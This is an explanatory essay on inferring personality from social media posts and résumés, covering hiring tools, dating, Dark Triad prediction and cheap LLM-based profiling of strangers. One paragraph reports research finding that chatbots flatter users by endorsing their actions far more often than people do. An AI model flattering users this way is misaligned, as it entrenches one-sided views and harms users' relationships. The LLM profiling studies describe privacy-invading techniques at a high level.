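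Most figures on adoption do not measure personality inference. Fisher Phillips puts the share of employers who screen social media at roughly 70 percent. The job site CareerBuilder got the same figure from a survey in 2018, so Fisher Phillips's figure may be eight years old. *HR Weeds Out Applicants Through Public Social Searches* (Maurer, 2016) reports a survey by the Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body, in which 36 percent of employers said they had rejected a candidate in 2015 because of something they found online, such as illegal activity or a discrepancy with the application. Both surveys covered searches by hand, and neither shows how many employers use software to infer personality.

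Two other figures are less relevant than they look. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of employers use an automated system to rank or filter candidates, but a simple keyword search would count as such a system. *The Unbearable Darkness Of Being (In The Job Market)* (Koizumi, Dhingra and Hasan, 2026) repeats a report that 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies use Humantic AI and Crystal. Sales teams also use these products to prepare for customer meetings, so a company counted in that figure may never have applied them to a job candidate.

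### The audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

*Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) reports an external test of both products by a team at New York University. Both return scores on DiSC, a scheme popular in business training with scales for dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Humantic AI also returns Big Five scores.

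The auditors could test the software without knowing anyone's true personality, because the vendors assume that personality is stable and that their software measures it. If so, a person's score should not depend on details unrelated to the person. The team submitted different versions of the same people's material and compared the scores. They changed the file format of a résumé, added or removed a link to a LinkedIn profile, and compared résumés with social media profiles. To test the effect of time, they resubmitted the same document and compared documents that a person had written months apart.

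The auditors measured stability in several ways, because a single measure can miss a problem. Rank-order stability, measured by a correlation, is how well people keep their positions relative to each other. Locational stability is how well scores as a whole stay at the same level. If every applicant scored ten points lower with a PDF than with plain text, the correlation would not show it, but an applicant who uploaded a PDF would rank below an otherwise identical one who pasted in plain text. The auditors also calculated the total change in each person's scores.

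Crystal frequently gave the same résumé different scores as a PDF and as plain text. Humantic AI's scores changed when the résumé contained a LinkedIn link. Both products gave unstable scores across a person's résumé and online profiles, and across their older and newer documents. Rhea and colleagues also found that Humantic AI persistently linked the material it scored to other data, and that the links were often wrong. An applicant could therefore get a score based partly on somebody else's profile.

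A slightly different score might be reasonable for a résumé from this year, which contains new information, but a score that changes with the file format is harder to defend because the format contains no information about personality. Even if the PDF and plain-text scores had correlated at 0.9, about one applicant in seven would, by the arcsine formula, score above the median in one format and below it in the other.

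The auditors concluded that neither product could count as a valid testing instrument. The instability alone justifies this conclusion, because a measure that changes for irrelevant reasons cannot measure a stable trait well. The results apply to the versions on sale before 2022, and only a new audit could show whether later versions are more stable.

### Traits from résumés

Language models can also be poor at inferring personality from résumés. Koizumi and colleagues collected résumés and answers to a 30-question Big Five test from 72 students at an American university. Three small open models used the résumés to classify each student as high or low on every trait. Their accuracy ranged from 44 to 63 percent, while guessing would usually give about 50. On openness, about 45 of the 72 students counted as high, so a program that always answered "high" would have done as well as the best of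 the three models.

The models mostly repeated the good impression that a résumé is meant to give. One model, gpt-oss-20B, rated all 72 students high in conscientiousness and none high in neuroticism. After allowing for chance, the researchers found almost no agreement between the models, and they warn that different hiring systems may rate the same résumé very differently. The conscientiousness ratings suggest a milder problem. The other two models rated 68 and 61 students high, so all three rated most students favorably and disagreed only about the rest.

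The researchers then had another model, from DeepSeek, rewrite each résumé to suit a particular job. Although the students' personalities had not changed, gpt-oss-20B's accuracy on extraversion fell from 63 to 44 percent, while Llama 3.1's rose from 46 to 56 percent. The rewritten résumés also usually got higher ratings for suitability for the job, and two of the models gave almost all of them a 4 or a 5 out of 5. The models tested were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so stronger ones might do better. The prompt also told them to judge even from incomplete evidence and never to refuse.

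Software trained on real applicants has done somewhat better. In *Machine learning in recruiting*, Grunenberg, Peters and colleagues (2024) used data from 8,313 people registered with an Australian agency that finds jobs for students. Each had taken a 20-question personality test and written a short answer about something they would like to learn, and most had uploaded a CV. The predictions correlated with the test scores at 0.18 using the short answers, 0.24 using the CVs and 0.25 using both. Predictions from gender alone correlated at 0.06. Extraversion was the easiest trait to predict, at 0.33.

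Grunenberg and colleagues call this accuracy "moderate at best" and warn employers not to let such a model make the final decision. They suggest using it to choose interview questions or to recommend vacancies to applicants.

### Identical CVs, different scores

Instability also affects hiring software that doesn't claim to measure personality. Privacy International, a campaign group, tested two products, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. Both score how well a CV matches a job description. Manatal also collects public social media data to build profiles of applicants, but the tests did not cover that feature.

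Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes how two staff members each wrote a plain CV, one for a legal job and the other for a technical job. They also had ChatGPT write each of them a second CV from their work history and the full job listing. They created ten identical listings for each job and applied to all ten with the same CV.

On Manatal, one ChatGPT-written CV scored both 55 and 78 percent in identical applications. On Talenteria, the legal candidate's own CV sometimes scored above 6 out of 10 and sometimes below 6, the cutoff the testers had set for automatic rejection. The same person could therefore have got an interview or been rejected by chance. The automatic sorting was also faulty, rejecting two technical applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

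Talenteria also offers video interviews with an AI interviewer. The testers gave the same scripted answers in 16 sessions, and the scores for the legal job ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. Part of that variation may be reasonable, because the interviewer generated different follow-up questions each time. The testers always replied that they would have to get back to it, which may have sounded worse after some questions than after others.

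Both products generally favored the ChatGPT-written CVs, even though these had blanks where the degree and university should have been. Privacy International thinks the reason may be matching keywords, since ChatGPT had the job listing to copy from.

Talenteria (2026) replied with a similar explanation. It added that human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently and that its product only supports recruiters. It also said that it has since replaced its GPT-4-generation models with newer ones and now lets recruiters override the match score. Manatal did not reply. The point about human reviewers is fair, although a recruiter can be asked for their reasons. The tests used CVs from only two people, so they show that large swings can happen but not how often they do.

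### From posts to job performance

Suppose a tool had none of these faults. An employer would still need the trait to say something about how well a person will do the job. If posts reveal performance only by revealing the trait, the two correlations multiply:

*r*(posts, performance) = *r*(posts, trait) × *r*(trait, performance)

Multiplying 0.35 for the first link by 0.2 for the second gives 0.07. The 0.35 is a reasonable figure for trained software, near the middle of the range in the 2018 meta-analysis of digital footprints.

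The correlation of 0.2 between personality and job performance is also supported, but only for conscientiousness. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined decades of research on hiring methods and found a correlation of 0.19 for conscientiousness and about 0.1 or lower for the other four traits. Correlations were higher for questionnaires that ask specifically about behaviour at work, at about 0.25 for conscientiousness. These figures are already corrected upward for errors in supervisors' performance ratings. For an average trait other than conscientiousness, scores inferred from posts would therefore have a correlation with performance of about 0.035 or less.

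A correlation of 0.07 accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in people's performance. If an employer hired the top-scoring tenth of applicants, about 55 percent of those hired would perform better than the median applicant, compared with 50 percent if the employer chose at random. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by fixed rules, correlate with performance at about 0.42 in the same review. Hiring the top tenth by interview score would raise the share to about 79 percent.

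An employer that hires thousands of people might still gain a little from 0.07, but the gain would have to outweigh the price of the tool and the harm of turning away good applicants for a poor reason.

The multiplication would give too low a figure if posts also revealed performance in ways other than through personality. Grunenberg and colleagues found something like this with CVs. They asked 3,469 of the applicants which of eight fields, such as finance or programming, interested them. Personality scores from the questionnaire correlated with these interests at only 0.05 on average, while those predicted from CVs correlated at 0.14. The second correlation should have been about 0.01 if the CVs had revealed interests only through personality.

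The researchers suggest that the predicted scores contain less random error than the questionnaire scores and reflect more work-related differences. Random error alone is not a plausible explanation, because it would mean that only about 13 percent of the variation in questionnaire scores was real. A simpler possibility is that a CV full of accounting courses directly shows an interest in accounting. The software would then be useful, but not as a measure of personality, and an employer could get the same information by reading the CV or asking the applicant.

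### Screening out a trait

Employers can also use personality scores to exclude people. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants have a trait the employer does not want. The software flags 70 percent of the applicants who have the trait (its sensitivity) and clears 70 percent of those who don't (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Do not have it | 270 | 630 | 900 |
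| All applicants | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

Suppose software screens 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom have a particular trait, and classifies about 70 percent of each group correctly. It would flag about 340 people, and about 270 of them would not have the trait. A recruiter who rejected everyone flagged would be wrong about roughly four in five of them. Most of the flags are wrong because applicants without the trait are nine times as common as those with it.

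Current tools are unlikely to achieve those rates. If scores follow a bell curve, the rates correspond to a correlation of about 0.5 between the software's scores and the trait. At a correlation of 0.35, flagging the same number of people would catch about 58 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 282. If the employer flagged only the 50 people with the highest scores, about 36 of those flags would still be wrong, and 86 of the 100 people with the trait would not be flagged.

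The results get worse as the trait gets rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 applicants had it, software with the original 70 percent rates would correctly flag 14 of them and wrongly flag 294 others. Conduct screening has the same problem, since few applicants are likely to be dangerous. But a person can read a flagged post and dismiss an obvious mistake, which is not possible with a trait score.

### The case for using it

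Supporters of the technology compare it with the people who make these decisions now. In field experiments using matched applications, American employers have repeatedly called back Black applicants less often than equally qualified white ones. Recruiters are also poor judges of personality. In the earlier studies that Grunenberg and colleagues cite, people who read CVs or LinkedIn profiles could judge only extraversion better than chance. Their best average across all five traits was 0.08, compared with 0.25 for the software. The figures come from different groups of applicants, but the gap is large enough that the software probably judges traits better.

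Applying the same criteria to everyone, which Talenteria cites in defence of software, does not make personality inference fair, because the software also applies the same mistakes to everyone. GPT-4, for example, exaggerated the gap in agreeableness between men and women. A biased product can affect hiring at every employer that buys it, not just at one company as a biased recruiter would.

Another argument for using social media posts is that applicants can fake a questionnaire. Posts written years ago for friends are harder to fake, but this advantage lasts only until applicants expect employers to read them. Applicants can then delete old posts, write new ones for employers or have a chatbot polish everything. The experiment with rewritten résumés shows how easily such changes could alter the result. People without the time or skill to tidy up their accounts would be at a disadvantage.

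Research on cybervetting, the practice of looking up applicants online, gives little reason to think that posts help employers choose. In a study published in 2016, Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues had recruiters rate the suitability of students applying for full-time jobs by looking at their Facebook profiles. The researchers later asked the students' new supervisors how well they were doing. The recruiters' ratings correlated with job performance at between −0.13 and −0.04, so students with higher ratings did no better at work, or slightly worse. The ratings also did not predict who would leave, and they tended to be higher for women and white applicants.

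Recruiters made the ratings in the Facebook study, and software might find something useful that they missed. A vendor could show this by comparing its software's scores with later job performance, as the study did with the recruiters' ratings. Without such a test, the claim that software reads posts better than recruiters is only a claim about personality scores, which predict performance weakly.

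Many recruiters look applicants up to confirm that the jobs on a CV are real or to check for serious misconduct, neither of which requires inferring personality. But the search also shows them an applicant's race, religion or pregnancy, and most employers have no written rules about what to ignore. Applicants tend to dislike these searches. Stoughton and colleagues found in 2015 that people who learned of one thought the hiring process less fair, whether or not they got the job.

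Career guidance is the most promising use. Brookings' *Digital footprints and job matching* suggests that software could infer a can-do attitude from optimistic posts, or confidence from the use of a fitness app, and use these traits to match people with jobs. These are proposals rather than findings. Margaret Kern and colleagues provide better evidence. In 2019, they estimated the personalities of 128,279 Twitter users in 3,513 occupations and found that people in similar jobs had similar profiles. They argued that this could help others find suitable work.

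People tweet about their work, though, so part of the similarity may come from the job rather than from the person who chose it. A programmer may sound like other programmers because they all discuss software. The study also doesn't show whether people are good at their jobs or enjoy them. Grunenberg and colleagues list much the same gaps in their own research, including whether applicants matched this way would be happier, work better or stay longer.

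A wrong inference about personality usually does less harm in career guidance than in hiring, because the user can ignore a bad suggestion. *When the job hunts you* (Kaye, 2020) imagines a future service in which job seekers sign up, see each match first and decide whether the employer gets their profile. But if a job site uses inferred traits to choose which vacancies to show, someone wrongly labeled an introvert may never find out about the sales jobs it left out.

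### Who has been harmed

Predictim, a Californian start-up, sold ratings of babysitters. *The Washington Post* reported in November 2018 that parents could pay about $25 for a scan of a sitter's posts on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. Predictim rated the sitter's risk of drug abuse, bullying and harassment, and of being disrespectful or having a bad attitude. The ratings therefore mixed conduct, which a parent might be able to check, with judgments of character. Sitters had to agree to the scan, but one who refused could lose the job.

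Predictim sold ratings of individual babysitters' character based on their social media posts. One mother received a report that rated a 24-year-old sitter slightly above the lowest level of risk for bullying and for a bad attitude. The report did not identify the posts responsible, so neither woman could tell whether the software had misread a joke. After an article about the case appeared, Facebook and Twitter restricted Predictim's access to their data, and the company suspended its launch. The case does not show that the sitter lost work because of the ratings.

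The 2015 survey shows that some people lose jobs because of what employers find online. Its examples are illegal activity and false statements in applications, and some of those rejections may have been justified. These examples are evidence about conduct checks, not personality inference. The people who got inconsistent scores from Manatal and Talenteria were testers, so the scores did not harm them.

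The Daily Dot's *Lawsuit Claims Eightfold AI Scored Job Applicants Using Billions of Data Points* (2026) describes a suit that accuses a large hiring platform of using more personal data than it had disclosed to judge applicants. The allegation is so far unproven.

Critics most fear that an employer will reject a suitable applicant because software has misread their personality from their posts. The error rates make this likely wherever employers rely on such scores. Few individual cases are well documented, but that is only weak evidence that such rejections are rare, because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were turned down.

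## Dating, friendship and social standing

Someone can lose a date or a friendship, as well as a job, because of a personality label. Others may avoid them or treat them as the stereotype suggests, and the labelled person may start to conform to it. Most of the evidence concerns types that people declare, often after taking an online quiz. Inferring a type from posts adds another risk, because the software may assign a different type from the one the person would have declared.

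### Types in South Korean social life

MBTI types are part of everyday conversation in South Korea. The market research firm Embrain surveyed 1,000 adults aged 19 to 59 in 2023, and 78 percent said someone had asked them their type. Asia Economy's *MBTI Replacing Blood Types* also reports that 48 percent had asked someone else, and that 83 percent warned against generalising too quickly from the answer.

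Some young Koreans use types to decide whom to date. In Kim's *Dating Only People with Matching MBTI*, an account of a 2022 CNN report, a student named Yoon says he does not get along with T (thinking) types and seems compatible with ESFPs. The Korea Times' *Dating in Korea* (2026) describes young people who also check a date's social media, but for views on issues such as gender equality. Interest in types has lasted, and in December Cho (2026) reported for the Korean news site Insight on an office worker's popular post about the strict dating standards of "NT" types and how to win them over.

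Someone who avoids all Myers-Briggs T (thinking) types rejects many people over a letter that could easily change if they retook the questionnaire. Letters inferred from posts are even less reliable.

People also guess each other's personality types without any test. *'Are you a T?' is a new put-down in South Korea* (No, 2024) describes how people ask this question when someone's reply sounds cold. The speaker infers a personality type from a single remark, which is less evidence than most software uses.

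A personality type can also comfort people. A woman told The Korea Times that she had mild depression at boarding school and felt understood when a teacher explained her MBTI result. She had taken the test with a certified practitioner and heard the result from someone she knew, which is very different from a stranger running her posts through a program.

### Job adverts that name types

The clearest cases of exclusion come from job adverts. In January 2022, a café in Seoul's Mapo district invited extraverts to apply and barred ENTJs and ESFJs. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *Companies Hiring Part-Time and Full-time Employees with MBTI* found eight businesses that set MBTI conditions in adverts on three part-time job sites. All were cafés or restaurants, and most preferred extraverts.

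Asia Economy's *"ESFJ Types Are Not Eligible"* reports on a café advert that barred five MBTI types. Such a ban can exclude a cheerful introvert who could have answered an advert for cheerful staff. Some readers still defended the advert, saying that employers had always advertised for "cheerful and bright people" and were now doing so in MBTI terms.

Other employers named the types they wanted. A food distributor hiring delivery staff preferred ENFPs, ESTJs and ISTPs, according to Asia Economy's *"Introduce Yourself Using MBTI"*. The article also reports online posts by people who said they had lost part-time work because of their type. These accounts describe the harm directly, but they are anonymous and involve types that people declared rather than types inferred from their writing.

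Asking applicants about MBTI seems to have been uncommon among larger employers. In a 2022 labour ministry survey, 23 of 752 companies, or 3.1 percent, had done so. Asia Economy's *"Passionate Mediator?" MBTI Penetrating Korean Society* reports that six of the 23 said the answer did not affect their decisions. Small cafés may be more likely to ask.

Many Koreans trust the MBTI but do not want employers to use it. The job sites Albamon and JobKorea surveyed 612 students, workers and job seekers in 2022, and 75 percent said they mostly or completely trusted MBTI results. Yet 61 percent opposed asking for them in hiring, according to DIODEO's *MBTI 대체로 믿지만, 취업할 땐 NO* (roughly, "Mostly trust MBTI, but not for getting a job", 2022). Of the opponents, 81 percent feared prejudice against particular types and 53 percent thought applicants could fake the type a company wanted.

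The same dispute reached Japan in 2024, when social media users shared lists of MBTI types that employers should not hire. Asia Economy's *"MBTI: Don't Hire These Types of People"* cites the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, which compared the lists to older prejudice against people with blood types B and AB.

### How people come to fit a label

Blood types show that a label can influence how people describe themselves even when it contains no information about their personality. Kengo Nawata (2014) analysed surveys of more than 10,000 people in Japan and the United States and found no meaningful link between blood type and personality. But Akira Sakamoto and Kenji Yamazaki (2004) found that in Japanese surveys from 1978 to 1988, people's self-descriptions moved towards the blood-type stereotypes as belief in them spread. These surveys recorded only self-descriptions, so they do not show that anyone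 behaved differently.

Experiments have found that personality labels can change behaviour. In 1978, Mark Snyder and William Swann asked some students to find out whether a stranger was an extravert, and others to find out whether a stranger was an introvert. Students looking for an extravert tended to choose questions such as how the person would liven up a party. Listeners who heard only the strangers' answers judged those questioned as extraverts to be more outgoing, because the questions had drawn out answers that seemed to confirm the label.

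In 1981, Russell Fazio and colleagues found that people who had answered questions meant for extraverts later described themselves as more extraverted than people who had answered questions meant for introverts. The first group also acted more extraverted with someone new.

Someone who reads "introvert" in a chatbot's profile of a date could ask only about quiet evenings at home and conclude that the profile was right. However, the experiments that showed this kind of bias were short laboratory meetings between strangers, and the students had to choose from a list with many leading questions. Later experiments found that people often prefer more informative questions when they can choose them. Classroom research also suggests that false expectations usually have small effects outside the laboratory. A partner of several years has plenty of other evidence to weigh against a label.

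In 2014, the dating site OkCupid disclosed that it had told some pairs with a compatibility score of 30 percent that their score was 90 percent. The chance that a first message led to a conversation rose from about 10 to about 17 percent. The score came from users' answers to questions rather than from their posts, but the experiment shows that people act on a number they cannot check. OkCupid did not report whether these pairs formed lasting relationships.

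### Whether similar people make better couples

Research gives little support for the idea that filtering by type reliably finds better partners, a benefit that would make the practice less harmful. Most of this research uses the Big Five rather than MBTI types.

In 2010, Portia Dyrenforth and colleagues studied more than 11,000 married couples in Australia, Britain and Germany. Similarity between the partners' personalities explained less than half of one percent of the differences in relationship satisfaction, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07 at most.

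Attraction is hard to predict too. In 2017, Samantha Joel and colleagues gave people questionnaires covering more than 100 traits and preferences, then sent them on speed dates. A machine-learning model could partly predict who would be popular and who would like many of their dates, but it could not predict which two people would be especially attracted to each other, which a matching service needs to know.

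A 2023 review by Tanya Horwitz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values but only 0.08 between their levels of extraversion. Young Koreans who check a date's values are therefore checking something couples tend to share. This does not prove that shared values make a relationship last, since people may meet partners in places where others think like them.

A partner's own personality matters somewhat more to relationship satisfaction than similarity between partners does. A 2010 meta-analysis by John Malouff and colleagues found that people were less satisfied when their partner was high in neuroticism, with a correlation of −0.22. Four-letter personality types, such as INFJ, leave out neuroticism, the trait most strongly linked to a partner's satisfaction in that analysis.

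Inferring neuroticism from posts would do little to predict a partner's satisfaction. If the inferred scores correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.3, their expected correlation with the partner's satisfaction would be about −0.07, calculated by the same multiplication as for job performance.

Some dating services match people by personality. A Korea Times column describes apps that prioritize matching by MBTI type, which users normally enter themselves. Others have begun to infer personality. In November 2025, Match Group said that its app Tinder was testing a feature called Chemistry in New Zealand and Australia. The feature asks users questions and, with their permission, examines the photos on their phones to learn about their interests and personality. An app that infers personality can affect whom people meet without showing anyone the personality it inferred, so a user may never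 know that a wrong inference hid a possible partner.

### Asking a chatbot about a partner

People also ask chatbots about people they know. *AI Knows All Our Relationship Problems. Is That an Issue?* (Khalifa, 2026) describes people who use ChatGPT to interpret text messages and deal with arguments. In *What happens when ChatGPT knows your dating life better than your friends?* (2026), the relationship therapist Shirli Grayfner says AI may improve how couples communicate, but warns that relying on it for every interpretation can disconnect people from their own feelings.

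Asking a chatbot what a message might mean is less risky than asking what kind of person sent it. A reader can consider several meanings of "fine, do what you want" and then ask the sender which was intended. If the chatbot says the sender is a narcissist, any denial can look like further proof.

The chatbot also gets a biased sample. Someone angry with a partner will probably paste in the worst argument rather than a month of ordinary messages about shopping. Even without a quarrel, a model can wrongly infer a lasting trait from one unusual week, as happened in Zhu and colleagues' interviews.

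Chatbots tend to side with the user as well. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven language models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, though newer models may flatter less. In their experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, talking to a flattering model made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. This is direct evidence that a one-sided account and an agreeable chatbot can damage a relationship, although the experiments did not involve personality labels.

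If someone asks an AI to diagnose their partner, the partner may eventually read the conversation. Haupt (2026), in *The New Relationship Minefield*, reports that people are finding painful secrets in their partners' AI chats. A diagnosis requested in anger can hurt the partner even if the person who asked for it never believed it.

### Being called a psychopath

The "Dark Triad" labels do far more damage than "introvert". They are narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), Machiavellianism (manipulation and deceit) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and a lack of empathy). Maxim Leberecht and colleagues predicted all three from Facebook updates in a study in the *Journal of Research in Personality* (2026). StudyFinds' *AI Can Tell If You're a Psychopath or Narcissist* (2026) describes the study in detail, but its headline greatly overstates what the study showed.

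The researchers used the 15 most recent updates from each of 266 people and their answers to a questionnaire for each trait. They turned the posts into numbers, such as word counts and measures of emotional tone, and added age and gender, for 144 features in total. They compared seven prediction methods. Random Forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had the lowest error for all three traits and clearly outperformed the other methods in 15 of 18 comparisons.

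Those results rank the methods but do not show how accurate the best one was. A method can have a lower error than six others and still do little better than giving everyone the average score. The study measured root-mean-square error, which depends on the scale of each questionnaire. StudyFinds notes that the figures are meaningful only when compared with each other.

An earlier study, *The dark side of Facebook* (Garcia and Sikström, 2013), has results that are easier to interpret. Garcia and Sikström collected 15 updates each from 304 people on the same recruitment site. Leberecht and colleagues probably reused this dataset, since they started with 304 people from an existing one. Garcia and Sikström's predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.29 for psychopathy, 0.16 for narcissism and 0.05 for Machiavellianism, though the Machiavellianism result could easily be chance.

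On the psychopathy scale, which runs from 0 to 12, the average was 3.23 and the standard deviation 1.92. Giving everyone the average score would therefore produce a typical error of 1.92 points. With a correlation of 0.29, the best possible straight-line prediction reduces it to

1.92 × √(1 − 0.29²) ≈ 1.84 points

Reading someone's posts would make the estimate about 4 percent more precise. The Random Forest model may have done better, but even a correlation of 0.5 would leave an error of 1.66 points.

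Suppose a program's predictions of psychopathy have a correlation of 0.29 with questionnaire scores, and it picks the 100 people with the highest predictions out of 10,000. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 5 of those people would be among the 100 highest scorers on the questionnaire, compared with about 1 if they were chosen at random. About 21 would score below the median.

The questionnaire is a weak standard. Its 12 yes-or-no questions come from a scale that its designers called "psychoticism", and the questionnaire's internal consistency was only 0.50. Two equally good versions would put a person on the same side of the median only about two-thirds of the time. Correcting for this measurement error raises the correlation with the underlying trait to about 0.41, but a prediction for one person would still be very uncertain.

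A high psychopathy score, even if accurate, does not make someone "a psychopath". Cockerill (2026) explains in *Bold, Mean, Disinhibited* that psychopathy is not an official psychiatric diagnosis and that everyone has the traits to some degree. Leberecht and colleagues warn that such predictions should only help a person decide, never serve as a label. In their study, the Machiavellianism predictions relied most on age and gender, so two people who wrote identical posts could get different scores for manipulativeness.

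The University of Liverpool's *People with personality disorders often use language differently* describes studies of 530 people's essays and 64 couples' conversations. People with more dysfunctional personalities used more negative emotion words. These are differences between groups, and someone going through a divorce may use the same words.

Cerulli and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, compared Reddit activity with questionnaire results and found that existing simple word-based measures of the Dark Triad had limited agreement with the questionnaires. Overtly toxic language was most strongly linked to sadistic and psychopathic tendencies, while other dark traits were harder to detect in the text. The study had only 114 participants, according to PsyPost's *the link between dark personality traits and online toxicity*.

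A false label such as "sadistic" could isolate someone who has done nothing wrong. *Dark personality traits spark moral disgust even when nobody gets hurt* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments in which signs of bad character, such as sadism, disgusted participants and made them want to avoid the person, even when no one was harmed. The participants were reacting to behaviour rather than to a program's label, so the experiments do not show how strongly people would react to a label alone.

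## Profiling people who never agreed to it

People who post publicly still have reason to object when a stranger profiles them, because the profile can include claims about them that they never published. For example, a program might read someone's posts about a sleepless week and a cancelled party and infer that the writer is a "neurotic introvert", which the writer never said and may not believe. The writer usually can't see the profile or correct it, and deleting the posts does not delete it.

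In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the difference with contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms people share it. A joke about a hangover may be appropriate among friends. If an employer turns the same joke into a low conscientiousness score, the recipient, the kind of information and the terms have all changed.

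Chen and colleagues also asked 60 people to rate imagined intrusions by a stranger. They rated facts stated outright as the least invasive, facts inferred from a single source as worse, and conclusions pieced together from several sources as the worst. Yet the same people disagreed about whether systematic profiling from public data invades privacy, rating it anywhere from "not an invasion" to a very severe one.

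### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

An accurate profile can expose something a person chose to keep private, such as a tendency to anxiety. An inaccurate one defames the person, in the everyday sense, by attaching a false description to their name. A more accurate model produces fewer false descriptions but exposes more private traits. Someone wrongly labelled unstable may also have to reveal a test result or details of their health to correct the mistake.

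But the two harms are not equally common, and many accurate inferences are harmless. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to judge inferences about themselves. The participants uploaded their chat histories, and a program listed inferences that a language model could make from them. Each person chose six that stood out, and the program added as many as six more that it classified as sensitive, for a total of 215.

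Participants rated 77 percent of the inferences as accurate, and their comfort with the inferences averaged 4.0 out of 5. Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one. Twenty-two inferences were inaccurate and made participants uncomfortable, including one that treated a single request as a lasting habit. Another 15 were accurate but made participants uncomfortable, such as one related to a participant's gender identity.

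By these figures, about 65 percent of the inaccurate inferences caused discomfort, compared with 9 percent of the accurate ones. A more accurate model would therefore have prevented much of this discomfort, but not all of it.

Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them, giving these an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for intrusive but unsurprising ones. Their comfort also depended on who would use an inference and why. It averaged 3.75 if the AI company used the inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on the participant's behalf. Several participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the AI company but not with the others.

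The sample was small, fairly young and used to AI, and the inferences came from private chats rather than social media posts. Participants could also see each inference and the messages behind it. Someone profiled by a stranger can see neither, so the average of 4.0 is probably a poor guide to how comfortable that person would be.

### What an outsider can do with public posts

Profiling a stranger used to take hours of searching and reading. A language model with web search can now do most of that work. It gathers public pages about a person, discards those that seem to be about someone else, extracts facts and clues, and uses these to search again. It then combines weak clues into conclusions that no single page contains.

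One volunteer in Chen and colleagues' study had posted from cafés near work in one city, from another city at weekends, and from expensive restaurants in both. The researchers' system inferred the volunteer's weekly journeys, where the family home was, and roughly how wealthy the volunteer was. The volunteer confirmed the conclusions and was shocked by them.

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, tested a similar system on invented social media users, which let them control exactly what each account gave away. The two studies compare as follows:

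| | Chen and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People profiled | 30 real volunteers | 50 invented users |
| Material | Public web pages, including social media | Ten posts per user, with pictures |
| Information sought | 17 categories | 28 attributes |
| Success | 92% of the facts found were right | 71% of the attributes given away were inferred at least roughly |
| Average time per person | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
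| Cost per person | Under $3, with a different model | Not reported |

The 92 percent success rate is precision, the share of the system's inferences that the volunteers themselves judged correct, so it does not show how much the system missed. The 71 percent rate is recall, the share of the true details that the system found, and it counts vague answers such as the right city without the district.

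The low cost and the short time in Chen and colleagues' study come from different models. GPT-4.1 took six minutes per volunteer. The cost of under $3 was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 21 minutes per person in an earlier test on 30 computer scientists. Three doctoral students given the same task averaged 18 minutes and found about 15 facts per person, all correct, while Gemini found 96, of which 93 percent were correct. Researchers leave an unusually rich public record, so the system would probably find less about most people.

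An outsider may not need a special system to profile someone. Chen and colleagues gave the AI assistants built into major social platforms only randomly chosen usernames, and most of the assistants could produce a fairly complete profile.

Peng and colleagues' results show how much depends on combining posts. About 63 percent of the attributes given away required clues from more than one post. Pictures mattered too, because a model that read only the text found just 34 percent of the attributes. To measure how serious the exposure was, they gave each answer a score *g* from 0 to 1 for how specific it was, and each attribute a weight *s* from 1 to 5 for how sensitive it was:

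exposure = Σ(*g* × *s*) / Σ*s*

Suppose an account reveals a home address with a sensitivity of 4 and a hobby with a sensitivity of 1. A program that gets the hobby exactly right but only half of the address scores (0.5 × 4 + 1 × 1) / 5, or 0.6. Peng and colleagues' system scored 0.55 on average. When they removed the step that checked its evidence, it got 74 percent of attributes at least roughly right, more than before, but its score fell to 0.50 because the answers were vaguer or concerned less sensitive attributes.

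Both studies included personality, but neither shows that such a system can infer it well. Chen and colleagues grouped personality traits with values and beliefs. In the test on computer scientists, accuracy in that category averaged 52 percent, the lowest of the 17 categories, and ranged from 21 percent with GPT-4.1 to 100 percent with GPT-4o. Human checkers decided whether each claim was correct, and nobody took a personality questionnaire, so the figures can't be compared with correlations from Big Five studies.

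Peng and colleagues listed "psychological traits" among their 28 attributes but gave no separate result for them. A language model invented each user's traits, such as "meticulous, rational, introverted", then wrote posts containing clues to traits selected in advance. Finding those clues is easier than judging a real person, whose posts may contain none.

These systems are therefore much better at finding facts than at inferring personality. The correct facts could make a bad personality judgment more convincing, because a reader who sees the right employer, home town and hobbies in a profile may assume that its description of the person as disagreeable is equally reliable.

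### Admiral's car insurance discount

In 2016, the British insurer Admiral planned to infer drivers' personalities and use them to set prices. Its app, firstcarquote, would have offered first-time drivers a discount of 5 to 15 percent in exchange for access to their Facebook data, according to IT Pro's *Facebook bars Admiral from analysing users' posts to price car insurance*. The app would have analysed six months of posts and likes. Admiral said there was a "proven link between personality and how people drive".

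IBTimes UK's *Facebook posts used to calculate car insurance prices for new drivers* reports that short sentences, lists, and plans to meet friends at a definite time and place counted in a driver's favour. Exclamation marks and frequent use of words like "always" suggested overconfidence. Anyone who read this could have changed their writing without becoming a safer driver.

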